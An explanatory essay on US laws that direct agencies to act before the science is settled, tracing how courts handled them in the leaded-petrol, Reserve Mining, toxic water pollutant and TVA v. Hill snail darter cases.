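# Laws that tell agencies to act before the science is settled, and how courts have received them

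## What a precaution mandate is and how a court reviews one

A precaution mandate is a clause in a statute that directs an agency to prevent a harm without waiting for proof of it. Many of these clauses in United States federal law date from the 1970s, when Congress was setting up national programmes against pollution and workplace disease. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must act on air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health, and must set limits for common outdoor pollutants with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA does not have to show that anyone has fallen ill. The companies that would pay for a rule often sue to stop it, so judges have had to decide how much evidence an agency needs before it acts, and how much doubt it may resolve in favour of caution.

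The general idea is called the precautionary principle. Goldstein and Carruth (2003), in *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States*, cite the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 as one of its earliest substantial formulations. Under the declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The later Wingspread Statement dropped the conditions about seriousness and cost, and covered human health as well as the environment. Both are policy statements open to much interpretation, whereas a precaution mandate is enacted text that a court can enforce. American legislators seldom needed the principle's name to write such a mandate. Goldstein and Carruth regard the toxic air pollution provisions of 1990 as a clear case of the principle, yet they did not find the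 phrase in the published legislative history.

### From statute to courtroom

Congress passes a statute, an agency makes a rule under it, people affected by the rule sue, and a court upholds the rule or sets it aside. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, reproduced in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) *OSH Act of 1970* (1970), sets out a typical sequence. The Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, may first ask an advisory committee for recommendations. The Secretary then publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allows thirty days for written comments. The Secretary must hold a public hearing if an objector asks for one. Within sixty days of the hearing or the end of the comment period, the Secretary must issue the rule or decide against it, and must publish reasons. Anyone the rule may harm can petition a federal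 court of appeals before the sixtieth day after the rule is issued. The rule stays in force during the case unless the court orders otherwise.

The Administrative Procedure Act, in title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives courts the general power to "set aside" unlawful agency action and to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The second power gives environmental groups and trade unions a way to sue an agency that does too little. An agency's defeat in court is often temporary, since it may be able to return with better evidence or a fuller explanation.

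Judges reviewing a rule have three separate matters to decide, and they give the agency more room on some than on others.

One question for the court is what the statute permits. This is a question of law, which the Administrative Procedure Act assigns to the court. Between 1984 and 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they now decide the meaning themselves. Such a dispute can be argued largely without the science. For example, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (February 2026) withdrew the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to a danger to health and welfare. EPA mainly argued that the "best reading" of words such as "air pollution" and "contribute" does not cover global climate change.

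Another is whether the evidence supports the agency's facts, for example that a given amount of lead in a child's blood does damage. Here judges look for adequate support and do not try to establish who is right. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld EPA's lead standard in Lead Industries v. EPA (1980). Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NAAQS for Lead and Ozone* (1981) recounts that both sides had eminent experts and the court declined to choose between them.

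The remaining questions are matters of policy: whom to protect, which way to lean when studies conflict, and how wide to make the safety margin. Experiments can't answer them, so the court checks that the agency gave reasons and relied only on factors that Congress allowed. EPA's ozone standard shows how much freedom this leaves an agency. EPA concluded that ozone harms sensitive people at concentrations somewhere between 0.15 and 0.25 parts per million, and it loosened its limit from 0.08 to 0.12. The D.C. Circuit rejected challenges from industry, which called the new limit too strict, and from environmental groups, which called it too lax. The Environmental Law Reporter called judicial deference "a two-edged sword," since it protects lenient agencies as well as cautious ones.

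Courts use two tests for this kind of review. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency reasoned from the evidence and the factors the statute allows. Under substantial-evidence review, a court asks whether the record holds enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's finding, even if another reasonable person would reject it. The Administrative Procedure Act reserves the substantial-evidence test for decisions that follow a formal hearing, but Congress can require it for other decisions, as it did for workplace standards.

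### Whether to regulate, and how strictly

Before an agency can decide how strictly to regulate, it usually has to make a threshold finding, which establishes that it may regulate at all. Congress can write precaution into the threshold finding, the choice of how strictly to regulate, or both, and the Clean Air Act has used more than one of these arrangements over time.

Under the Act as Congress wrote it in 1970, EPA had to list pollutants that its head, the Administrator, judged to have "an adverse effect" on public health or welfare. EPA then set national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS) for the listed pollutants, with a margin of safety. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), a case about leaded petrol, the D.C. Circuit wrote that the decision to regulate required "proof of demonstrable harm", while the standards that followed "must be preventive in nature", as quoted in Thompson's *Margin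 of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*. A pollutant with worrying but inconclusive evidence against it could therefore go unlisted, and the margin of safety would never apply to it. In 1977 Congress replaced "has an adverse effect" with the endangerment wording, according to the amendment notes in title 42 of the U.S. Code. Since then precaution has applied both to listing pollutants and to setting standards.

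A threshold finding can also create a duty to regulate. Under the U.S. Code's *Emission Standards for Moving Sources* (2023), the EPA Administrator "shall" set standards for new-vehicle emissions that in his judgment contribute to dangerous air pollution. The 2009 greenhouse gas finding therefore required EPA to regulate vehicles, as the Congressional Research Service explained at the time in *Legal Consequences of EPA's Endangerment Finding*. An agency that does not want to regulate has good reason to resist making such a finding, or to withdraw it. When EPA rescinded the 2009 finding in 2026, it also repealed the vehicle standards.

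### Five kinds of wording

Five statutory formulas account for much of the litigation. The examples below come from the Clean Air Act, the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, and the federal law on colour additives in food, drugs and cosmetics.

| Wording | Example | If the evidence is inconclusive | Does cost count? |
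|---|---|---|---|
| Endangerment: "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | Clean Air Act, listing of pollutants and vehicle emissions | EPA may act on a reasoned prediction, but it has to make the finding | The trigger does not mention it |
| Margin of safety: "an adequate margin of safety" | Clean Air Act, NAAQS | Doubt can justify a stricter limit | No |
| "Unreasonable risk" | Toxic Substances Control Act | EPA must establish the risk before restricting the chemical | Not in judging the risk; yes in choosing the restriction |
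| "Reasonably necessary or appropriate" | OSH Act | OSHA must first show a significant risk | Feasibility limits how strict a toxics standard can be |
| Flat prohibition: "deemed unsafe" | Colour additives | The additive stays off the approved list | No |

The endangerment wording concerns future danger, and the phrase "in his judgment" leaves the forecast to a named official. EPA still needs evidence from which a danger can reasonably be anticipated, and a court will expect the agency to explain its reasoning.

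Margins of safety came from engineering. Thompson traces the phrase in federal safety law to a 1969 mining statute, which required hoisting cables with "a proper margin of safety". Engineers can test ropes and measure how much they vary, so they can come close to calculating the right margin for a hoist. Regulators can't do the same for air pollution. John Middleton, the federal air pollution commissioner, told senators in 1970 that identifying a level with no effects was "very likely not possible", and proposed setting standards somewhere below the lowest level at which researchers had seen effects. The Senate committee agreed, explaining that margins protect against "hazards which research has not yet identified". Nobody can measure such a hazard, so the size of the margin has to be a judgment. Thompson thought the concept too vague, and argued that it hid the economic considerations that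 regulators were weighing anyway. He wanted Congress to require an open comparison of risks and benefits. The D.C. Circuit instead held in Lead Industries that cost has no place in setting these standards, which settled the law but not whether officials still weigh cost in practice, as Thompson suspected.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, EPA considers risk and cost at different stages. It first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If the chemical does, EPA must restrict it enough to eliminate that risk. In choosing among restrictions, EPA must consider, as far as practicable, the chemical's benefits and the economic consequences. Before Congress amended the Act in 2016, EPA had to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect adequately. EPA bears the burden of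 showing the risk, but at the screening stage it must classify a chemical as high-priority if it still lacks the information to classify it as low-priority after its deadline and any extension have run out. A lack of information therefore leads to a full evaluation, which EPA has three years to complete, with a possible six-month extension, but does not by itself lead to a ban.

Read alone, the OSH Act's clause on toxic materials is strongly precautionary. It requires the Secretary to choose the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. But the Act defines any workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe or healthful employment, and the Supreme Court relied on those words in its 1980 Benzene decision to require a significant risk. Drafters therefore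 have reason to check whether a statute's definitions limit a precautionary clause.

Flat prohibitions leave an agency the least discretion. The U.S. Code's *Listing and certification of color additives for foods, drugs, devices, and cosmetics* bars approval of a colour unless the data "establish" that its use will be safe, so a gap in the data counts against the manufacturer. With a narrow exception for animal feed, a colour that the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds to induce cancer in people or animals "shall be deemed unsafe", however useful it is. The U.S. Code (2013) has a parallel rule for food additives, known as the Delaney Clause. The Endangered Species Act applies a flat prohibition to government projects. Under the U.S. Code's *Interagency cooperation*, each federal agency must "insure" that its actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species, and must use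 the best scientific and commercial data available. Even these rules depend on a finding of fact, such as that a dye causes cancer or that a project is likely to wipe out a species, and opponents who cannot argue about cost can still dispute that finding.

### Two kinds of error

An agency acting under uncertainty can mistakenly restrict something harmless or fail to restrict something harmful. More research reduces both risks, but it takes time, and people remain exposed in the meantime. Given the same evidence, an agency that becomes more willing to act will leave fewer harmful things unrestricted but will restrict more harmless ones.

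Let p be the probability that a substance is harmful, H the net loss from leaving it alone if it is, and C the loss from restricting it if it is not. The expected loss is pH from leaving it alone and (1 − p)C from restricting it, so restriction has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is nineteen times C, restriction is justified at any probability above 5%. A legal test that demanded 95% certainty would ignore the sizes of H and C, and would leave alone many substances that the calculation would restrict. Statutes do not contain this formula, and officials often have no defensible figure for p, which is much of the reason for writing a precaution mandate in words. Endangerment wording lowers the required showing from proof of harm to reasonable anticipation of it. Wording that excludes cost goes further, at least on paper, because with C at zero any probability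 above zero would justify a restriction. EPA avoids that result by judging which effects are likely enough to matter. In the ozone case, it had some evidence of harm below 0.15 parts per million but considered that harm too unlikely to require a lower limit, and the court upheld its decision.

What happens when an agency does nothing matters as much as how much evidence the law requires. A new colour additive stays off the market until the Secretary acts, so delay can keep out a safe product. With a workplace chemical, delay can instead leave workers breathing something harmful, because their exposure continues until OSHA acts.

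Benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, shows why neither error is easy to dismiss. According to Goldstein and Carruth, scientists had clearly established by 1977 that it causes cancer in people, and EPA listed it as a hazardous air pollutant that year but had still not regulated it six years later. In the eighteen years before the 1990 amendments, EPA listed only eight hazardous air pollutants and set emission limits for seven. On the other hand, researchers had demonstrated the leukaemia risk only at workplace concentrations roughly a thousand times higher than the highest expected outdoors, so the danger to the general public was an extrapolation, though perhaps a correct one.

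Congress lost patience in 1990 and listed 189 substances itself. A company that wanted one removed had to supply evidence that it was not dangerous. Goldstein and Carruth call this "pre-emptive" precaution because it replaces risk assessment. They distinguish it from "risk-based" precaution, which keeps the assessment but adds cautious assumptions or extra safety factors. They worry that the pre-emptive kind discourages research and draws attention away from the pollutants most likely to hurt people. They also see a bias in the historical evidence, because the European Environment Agency, in its review of ignored early warnings, collected cases in which acting sooner would have helped but did not look for cases in which a warning about a useful chemical had turned out to be mistaken.

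## 1970 to 1978: leaded petrol and the change from "will endanger" to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger"

In 1975 and 1976, two federal appeals courts decided what "endanger" means in cases about mining waste and leaded petrol. Congress wrote much of their answer into the Clean Air Act in 1977.

The mining case came first. From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, pulled out the iron with magnets and flushed the rest, about 67,000 tons a day, into Lake Superior. Duluth and several smaller towns drew their drinking water from the lake. The federal government sued in 1972, and three states eventually joined the suit. In 1973 the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained fibres nearly identical to a type of asbestos. Researchers had already linked inhaled asbestos to cancer in workers, but no one knew whether swallowing the fibres also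 caused cancer. A 139-day trial with more than 100 witnesses did not settle the question. The trial judge nevertheless found a substantial danger and in April 1974 ordered the company to stop its discharges at once, which meant closing the plant.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, suspended the order two days later and gave its full decision the next year. In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bright (1975) wrote for the court that the plaintiffs had shown no harm to public health so far and no imminent danger. But the water pollution statute covered pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The court read "endangering" to include potential harm, so an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that the fibres caused cancer was enough for the statute to apply.

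The court ordered the company to act despite the uncertainty, but set the deadlines according to the strength of the evidence. It gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land or shut down, and required quicker steps against dust in the air, where the evidence of danger was stronger. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*, the company did not begin putting its waste in an inland pond until 1980.

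A later ruling in the same dispute shows how much had depended on the word "endangering". Reserve's state permit banned "material adverse effects" on the water, and the trial court treated a reasonable medical concern as equivalent to such effects. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the Eighth Circuit did not accept that reasoning but upheld the fines because the waste had discoloured the lake.

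### EPA's evidence on lead

Refiners had added lead compounds to petrol since 1923 to stop engines knocking. By the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Section 211 of the 1970 Clean Air Act allowed EPA to control or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but people took it in from food as well as petrol, and many poor children also took it in from flaking paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975), the White House science office, a National Academy of Sciences panel and the federal health department criticised EPA's first health document, published in 1972. EPA then stopped trying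 to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that was dangerous and asked instead whether lead from petrol added significantly to a total that was already too high in many people.

EPA was slow to finish, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In October 1973 the D.C. Circuit gave the agency thirty days to decide. In November EPA issued a rule requiring refiners to cut lead in stages to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979.

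The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) sets out the agency's evidence. EPA took 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level. Clear poisoning appeared at 80 or more and symptoms could start at 50 to 60, so 40 was a cautious choice, though the Public Health Service already treated it as a sign of undue exposure. EPA then argued that many people were above that level, citing studies of police officers, postmen, car park attendants and others who worked near traffic, and data suggesting that up to a quarter of preschool children in substandard housing had elevated levels. The manufacturers relied on a seven-city study that found very few adults above 40, but EPA thought the study's methods were flawed.

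EPA used three kinds of evidence to show that airborne lead got into the blood. It calculated how much lead in the air would raise the blood lead of a typical adult with a typical diet to 40 micrograms, and found such concentrations in parts of the largest cities. It compared neighbourhoods within the same city, where diets were likely to be similar, and found more lead in people's blood where there was more in the air. It also had two small laboratory studies that controlled or accounted for diet, with results close to the calculation.

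EPA was more tentative about children and dust. Street dust in residential areas averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead, compared with a usual range of 2 to 200. Most of that lead came from exhausts, and about half of children between one and three eat things that are not food. EPA therefore hypothesized that children were swallowing lead from petrol.

### The panel and the full court

Lead manufacturers and refiners challenged the rule, and a D.C. Circuit panel struck it down by two votes to one. Judge Wilkey's opinion for the panel, published in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), required EPA to show that petrol contributed a "measurable increment" of lead to the body and that this increment caused a significant health hazard. He did not require lead from petrol to be harmful on its own, apart from lead in food or paint, and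 called that reading preposterous. He found fault with each of four of EPA's studies. One had a single subject, and another showed that people living near a New Jersey highway had more lead in their blood but did not prove that traffic was the cause. Judge Wright dissented, comparing this last objection to the tobacco industry's long refusal to accept the statistics on smoking and lung cancer.

The full court reheard the case and in March 1976 upheld the rule by five votes to four. Wright now wrote for the majority. He started from the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law that allows action against danger allows action before any injury. He also relied on the law's history. The House of Representatives had passed a bill requiring "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but the final Act dropped that requirement for health-based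 rules on fuels. EPA had to consider all the relevant evidence, but it could also make a policy judgment about risk.

Wright cited Reserve Mining as support, but it was less independent than it looks, because the Eighth Circuit had relied heavily on his own dissent from the panel decision.

The Ethyl Corporation also argued that even if the agency did not have to prove actual harm, it had to show that harm was probable. The majority rejected this too. It held that danger combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

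Some invented figures show how the idea works, though the opinion itself gives no formula. Suppose an agency measures severity in years of healthy life lost, and treats an expected loss of 500 years as a danger. Additive A would cause a loss of 1,000 years if the fears about it are correct, so the agency needs a probability of at least 50% before it can act. Additive B would cause a loss of 40,000 years, so a probability of 1.25% is enough. If the agency estimates from the evidence that the probabilities are 40% for A and 5% for B, the expected losses are 400 and 2,000 years. The agency may regulate B but not A, although the fears about B are much less likely to be right. Under the Ethyl Corporation's test, it could regulate neither.

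The majority did not require such numbers. It called comparing lead poisoning with cancer "a bizarre exercise in balancing horrors". It also did not have to decide how small a probability could be enough, because EPA claimed a "significant" risk of lead poisoning, which was more than the government had shown in Reserve Mining. In a footnote, the majority put some limits on the principle. It cited an earlier ruling that allowed a nuclear regulator to give only brief attention to a catastrophic reactor accident because the chance was so low, and it added that even a certain harm might be too small to justify a national rule.

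The majority also accepted EPA's practice of adding up exposures. If air and food each put 30 micrograms of lead into the blood, neither does much damage alone, but together they bring a person to 60. The Ethyl Corporation wanted petrol considered "in and of itself", an approach under which EPA could never have acted. The majority also treated the evidence cumulatively, asking whether many inconclusive studies together gave the rule a rational basis rather than looking for one decisive study. EPA could not rely on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could rely on trends, theoretical projections and suspected relationships that it could not fully prove. The majority conceded that the same record might well have supported a decision not to regulate lead.

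### The dissent

Wilkey's best argument was that lead exposure was a continuing situation, so the "best (and only convincing) proof" of potential harm was what had already happened. In his view, even professional gamblers assess risks from facts, and EPA was speculating unless it could point to past injuries. The argument seemed to suit lead well, since drivers had been burning leaded petrol for fifty years.

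The majority replied that emissions had been near their current level for only 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Almost everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get results sooner. Wilkey's test works well for hazards whose effects are quick and easy to recognise, but for a slow and widespread hazard, the proof he wanted would consist largely of the injuries the statute was supposed to prevent.

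The dissenters had a stronger case on the choice of studies. They said EPA had discarded some studies for failing to control for other sources of lead, then relied on others with the same flaw. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) defended EPA, as the majority had, arguing that confounding factors tend to hide real effects, so a negative result is more likely to be false than a positive one. This is only a partial answer, because confounding can also create an apparent link, for instance if the people who live beside busy roads also live with peeling lead paint. The two laboratory studies mattered more because they dealt with diet directly, but they had few subjects.

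### How closely judges should study the science

Wright thought that the more technical the evidence was, the more closely judges should study it, but only to learn whether the agency had been rational. They should then "take a step back" and uphold a rational decision even if they disagreed with it. The Environmental Law Reporter noted that Chief Judge Bazelon supplied the majority's swing vote but disagreed with it on this point. He believed that judges without scientific training were unreliable critics of scientific evidence and should concentrate on the agency's procedures, making sure that scientists and the public could see and challenge its reasoning.

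Judge Leventhal wrote a short statement in reply. He argued that Congress had told courts to review these rules for reasonableness, and that judges had to acquire whatever background knowledge that took. Otherwise they would be approving decisions they had not understood.

The panel's decision is good evidence for Bazelon's worry, because two judges read the studies carefully but rejected them one at a time and missed what they might show together. Yet a court that refused to look at the science would have trouble telling a reasoned prediction from a guess. The Supreme Court also greatly weakened Bazelon's alternative in 1978, when it held in Vermont Yankee, a case about nuclear licensing, that courts generally may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law requires.

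### What Congress changed in 1977

Congress began re-examining the Clean Air Act in 1975, largely because the clean-up deadlines it had set in 1970 were proving unrealistic, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). President Carter signed the amendments on 7 August 1977. Section 401 of Congress's *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), headed "Basis of administrative standards", rewrote the threshold findings.

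EPA could now act on fuels if "in the judgment of the Administrator" an emission caused or contributed to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Each phrase addressed a point the judges in Ethyl had disputed. "May reasonably be anticipated" replaced "will", which the industry had used to demand proof. "In the judgment" clarified that the finding involved an official's assessment. Wilkey had denied this, partly because section 211 lacked those words. "Contribute to" confirmed that EPA could consider a pollutant together with other sources.

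The House committee's report on the bill endorsed the full court's decision in Ethyl. The purposes it listed included preventing harm before it occurs, allowing the Administrator to weigh risks and project future trends, and considering all the sources of a pollutant together. The committee also wanted "public health" to include the health of unusually susceptible people, and it acknowledged that EPA would often have to work with limited data.

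The change in wording mattered even though EPA had already won. Its victory rested on a one-vote majority in one appeals court, which had deferred to the agency's reading of "will endanger". Another court might have preferred Wilkey's reading, as the panel had. The Ethyl decision also covered only the section on fuels. Congress put the new wording into the sections on common air pollutants, new factories and vehicles as well, so EPA could use the same forward-looking test in each.

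### Toxic water pollutants and the unknown

The 1972 water pollution law instead told EPA to set discharge limits for toxic pollutants that provide "an ample margin of safety". EPA was supposed to have limits in force by early 1974, but it issued none that year, partly because it thought its data would not survive a court challenge. Environmental groups sued, EPA agreed to a new timetable, and in early 1977 it issued limits for several chemicals. The D.C. Circuit decided two challenges to those limits on the same day in November 1978.

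One case concerned PCBs, a family of oily chlorine-based chemicals used in electrical equipment. Manufacturers had recently switched to PCBs with less chlorine, hoping these were safer. Most research, including studies showing cancer in rats, dealt with the older kind. EPA banned the manufacturers it regulated from discharging either kind. The industry argued that EPA should first have commissioned proper toxicity studies of the newer kind.

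In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), Judge Tamm upheld the ban. He called a duty to protect people against unknown dangers "a veritable paradox" because it requires knowledge of what is unknown. But Congress had told EPA to find a way to do it, and had required an "ample" margin of safety where other laws required only an "adequate" one. EPA could therefore use evidence about a familiar chemical to regulate a related one, and could base a ban on "strongly contested and merely suggestive proof" of cancer. If it had to prove causation separately for every chemical, it would never keep up with the laboratories inventing new ones.

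Tamm had voted against EPA both times in Ethyl. Here he applied the tougher substantial-evidence test and still upheld the agency, citing Ethyl. Ethyl was by now binding precedent, and the statute expressly required a margin of safety. He also noted that an agency has a heavy burden to justify leaving a chemical in use when the evidence that it causes cancer is firm, but may not have the same burden if it decides to wait when the evidence is only suggestive.

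The other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Hercules Incorporated v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978), shows how EPA turned an instruction to guard against the unknown into a numerical limit. For several species, EPA found the concentration of the pesticide endrin that killed half of the test animals in a short exposure. Pink shrimp were the most sensitive, at 0.037 parts per billion. EPA multiplied this by 0.1 to estimate a safe long-term level, and set its target for open water at 0.004. It assumed that river water would dilute a factory's waste about 375 times before wildlife had much contact with it, so it set the limit for the waste itself at 1.5 parts per billion (0.004 × 375). EPA also capped the total weight of endrin, so that a factory could not comply just by adding water.

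Most of the protection against unknown risks came from basing limits on the most sensitive species. An EPA expert explained that perhaps a hundred aquatic species were important enough to protect and that laboratories had usually tested six at most. Some of the untested species were probably more sensitive than those tested. A limit based on the average species would have left them unprotected, and even one based on shrimp might not have been strict enough.

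Hercules, which made the pesticide toxaphene, had field evidence from a biologist who had spent six years comparing the creek that received its waste with a clean estuary nearby. The biologist believed that toxaphene was not harming the free-swimming life in the creek, even though the concentration there was 200 to 400 times what EPA considered safe. This was serious evidence, and it came from real conditions, whereas EPA had tested toxaphene in tanks. But the study covered only one place, and Congress had deliberately chosen national limits after limits based on local waters had failed for years. The court let EPA choose between field studies and tank tests, and asked only whether the resulting limit fell within a "zone of reasonableness". The procedure also favoured EPA, which had to adopt its proposed limit unless the evidence at the hearing justified changing it.

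Velsicol, the maker of endrin, argued that EPA had to consider whether a factory could meet the limit. The court disagreed because the statute listed six factors, all concerning the chemical and the organisms it affects, and neither cost nor feasibility was among them.

These were complete victories for EPA, but by then Congress had decided that the toxics section was a failure. Members complained that EPA had regulated only six chemicals in five years, and they blamed the formal hearings more than the standard of proof. In December 1977 Congress kept the "ample margin of safety", replaced the formal hearings with simpler procedures, and listed 65 families of toxic substances itself. It also told EPA to set limits industry by industry, based on what available technology could achieve.

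## 1978: TVA v. Hill and the strict enforcement of an absolute prohibition

The Supreme Court decided Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill in June 1978. Unlike the lead and PCB cases, which were about how much evidence EPA needed, this case involved little dispute about evidence. The Authority no longer seriously denied that the dam it was building in Tennessee would wipe out a small fish or destroy its habitat. The Court had to decide whether the Authority could finish the dam anyway because of the money it had already spent.

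### The dam and the fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It planned a reservoir more than 30 miles long to bring development to a poor area, and expected the project to supply enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In August 1973 a biologist, David Etnier, discovered a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would cover. The fish apparently lived nowhere else, and it needed fast, clean water over gravel. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December, and the Interior Department listed the fish as endangered in 1975.

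Section 7 of the Act, as it then stood, required every federal agency to "insure" that actions it authorised, funded or carried out did not "jeopardize the continued existence" of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. Scientists, conservationists and local residents sued in February 1976. The trial judge found it "highly probable" that the dam would jeopardise the fish, but refused to halt the project. TVA had finished about 80% of it and stood to lose $53 million of the $78 million it had spent. An appeals court reversed that decision in January 1977 and ordered TVA to stop. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, spending had passed $100 million and TVA had little left to do except close the dam's gates.

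Congress had meanwhile kept funding the dam, even though TVA had been telling the appropriations committees about the fish since 1975. In 1976 and 1977 the committees stated in their reports that the Act did not prevent TVA from finishing the dam, and Congress passed the budget each time. In 1977 it added $2 million to move snail darters and other endangered species away from TVA projects.

### Why the Court stopped the dam

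Chief Justice Burger, writing for a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, began with the words of section 7. He reasoned that closing the gates was plainly an action TVA would carry out, and that TVA could not "insure" the survival of a fish by flooding the only place it lived. The language, he wrote, "admits of no exception".

Burger then looked at the qualification Congress had removed. A 1966 law had required agencies to preserve the habitats of threatened species only "insofar as is practicable" and consistent with their primary purposes. Most of the 1973 bills had a similar qualification, and a Sierra Club witness warned that agencies would use it to put their own projects first. The Senate passed a version of section 7 limited to what was "practicable", the House passed one without the limit, and the negotiators chose the House's. The Act also contained a few hardship exemptions,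 but none for federal agencies, and he inferred that Congress had wanted none.

TVA argued that Congress's continued funding of the dam had repealed the Act as it applied to Tellico. Burger rejected this because legislators who vote for a budget may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully. The money for Tellico was a small part of a lump sum for TVA, and the House's own rules barred changes to existing law in a spending bill. The committees had given their opinion of the Act, but Congress had not enacted that opinion.

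Burger acknowledged that the ruling would sacrifice the project's benefits and many millions of dollars, but he held that neither the Act nor the Constitution allowed judges to make "such fine utilitarian calculations". A House committee had called the value of the genetic heritage at stake "incalculable", since nobody could know which obscure plant might contain a cure for cancer. The Act was precautionary about the consequences of extinction. Biologists could predict what the dam would do to the snail darter but not what harm its loss would eventually cause, and Congress had decided that agencies should not take the chance. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit relied on Hill in Lead Industries when it held that the EPA could not consider cost in setting air quality standards.

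A judge who finds a violation can usually weigh the hardship to each side before deciding whether to issue an injunction, an order to stop. Burger accepted that general rule but held that Congress had already done the weighing when it gave endangered species "the highest of priorities". There was also no milder remedy that would have kept the fish alive once TVA closed the gates. The Court gave this second reason for Hill's injunction in Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo (1982), when it allowed the Navy to continue weapons training off Puerto Rico while applying for a water pollution permit. An absolute duty therefore leads automatically to an injunction only where nothing less will secure compliance.

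### The dissents

Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, thought section 7 covered only actions about which an agency still had a reasonable choice. He would not have applied it to a nearly finished dam. Courts had already excused nearly completed projects from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act.

Powell also worried about how far the ruling might reach. At oral argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer agreed that section 7 would apply even to the long-established Grand Coulee Dam if its operation endangered a species. By one estimate, 200,000 species might need listing. Powell found no sign that Congress had contemplated shutting down existing projects and read the committee reports as evidence that it had not.

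Burger replied that the words "carried out" would add nothing if section 7 applied only to projects awaiting approval or money. His reading of the text was stronger than Powell's, because TVA had yet to close the dam's gates, and closing them would flood the habitat. Powell was more persuasive about what legislators had in mind, since Burger conceded that they had never discussed a nearly finished project.

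Justice Rehnquist, writing alone, doubted the majority's reading but concentrated on the remedy. In Hecht Co. v. Bowles (1944), the Court had left judges free to refuse an injunction even under a wartime price-control law that provided that one "shall be granted". The Endangered Species Act merely allowed people to sue for an injunction. He argued that if the stronger wording had not removed a judge's discretion, the weaker wording could not have done so.

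That described well how courts usually treat injunctions, and the majority did not really explain why the weaker wording should leave judges less discretion. But using discretion to refuse the injunction would have let TVA do exactly what section 7 prohibited, in effect creating an exemption that Congress had left out.

### The exemption committee and the rider

Powell predicted that Congress would amend the Act, and it did so within five months. The new law created the Endangered Species Committee, called the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species survives. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017) describes how it works. Its members are six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. With at least five votes, they may exempt a project if it has no reasonable and prudent alternative, its benefits clearly outweigh those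 of alternatives that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest and regionally or nationally significant. The applicant must not have committed resources in a way that rules out the alternatives, and must pay for measures to reduce the harm.

The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption, largely because the benefits of finishing the dam did not justify even the remaining cost. TVA could not recover most of the money it had already spent, so that money was no reason to spend more. The trial judge and Powell had both relied heavily on the potential waste. The committee, unlike the courts, was free to weigh costs, and it still reached the same result as the Supreme Court majority.

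In 1979, Tellico's supporters attached a rider, a clause on a separate subject, to a spending bill. The rider ordered TVA to complete the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act. The Court had refused to treat earlier spending laws as a repeal because they contained no such order. President Carter signed the bill reluctantly, according to National Parks Traveler's *The God Squad*, and TVA closed the dam's gates that November.

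The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other streams and later found more populations, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022. Genetic research now suggests that it may be an eastern population of another darter rather than a separate species. Under an absolute rule, the outcome depends heavily on factual findings such as whether a fish is a separate species. In Hill, nobody had asked a court to review the Interior Department's findings, so the Court accepted them.

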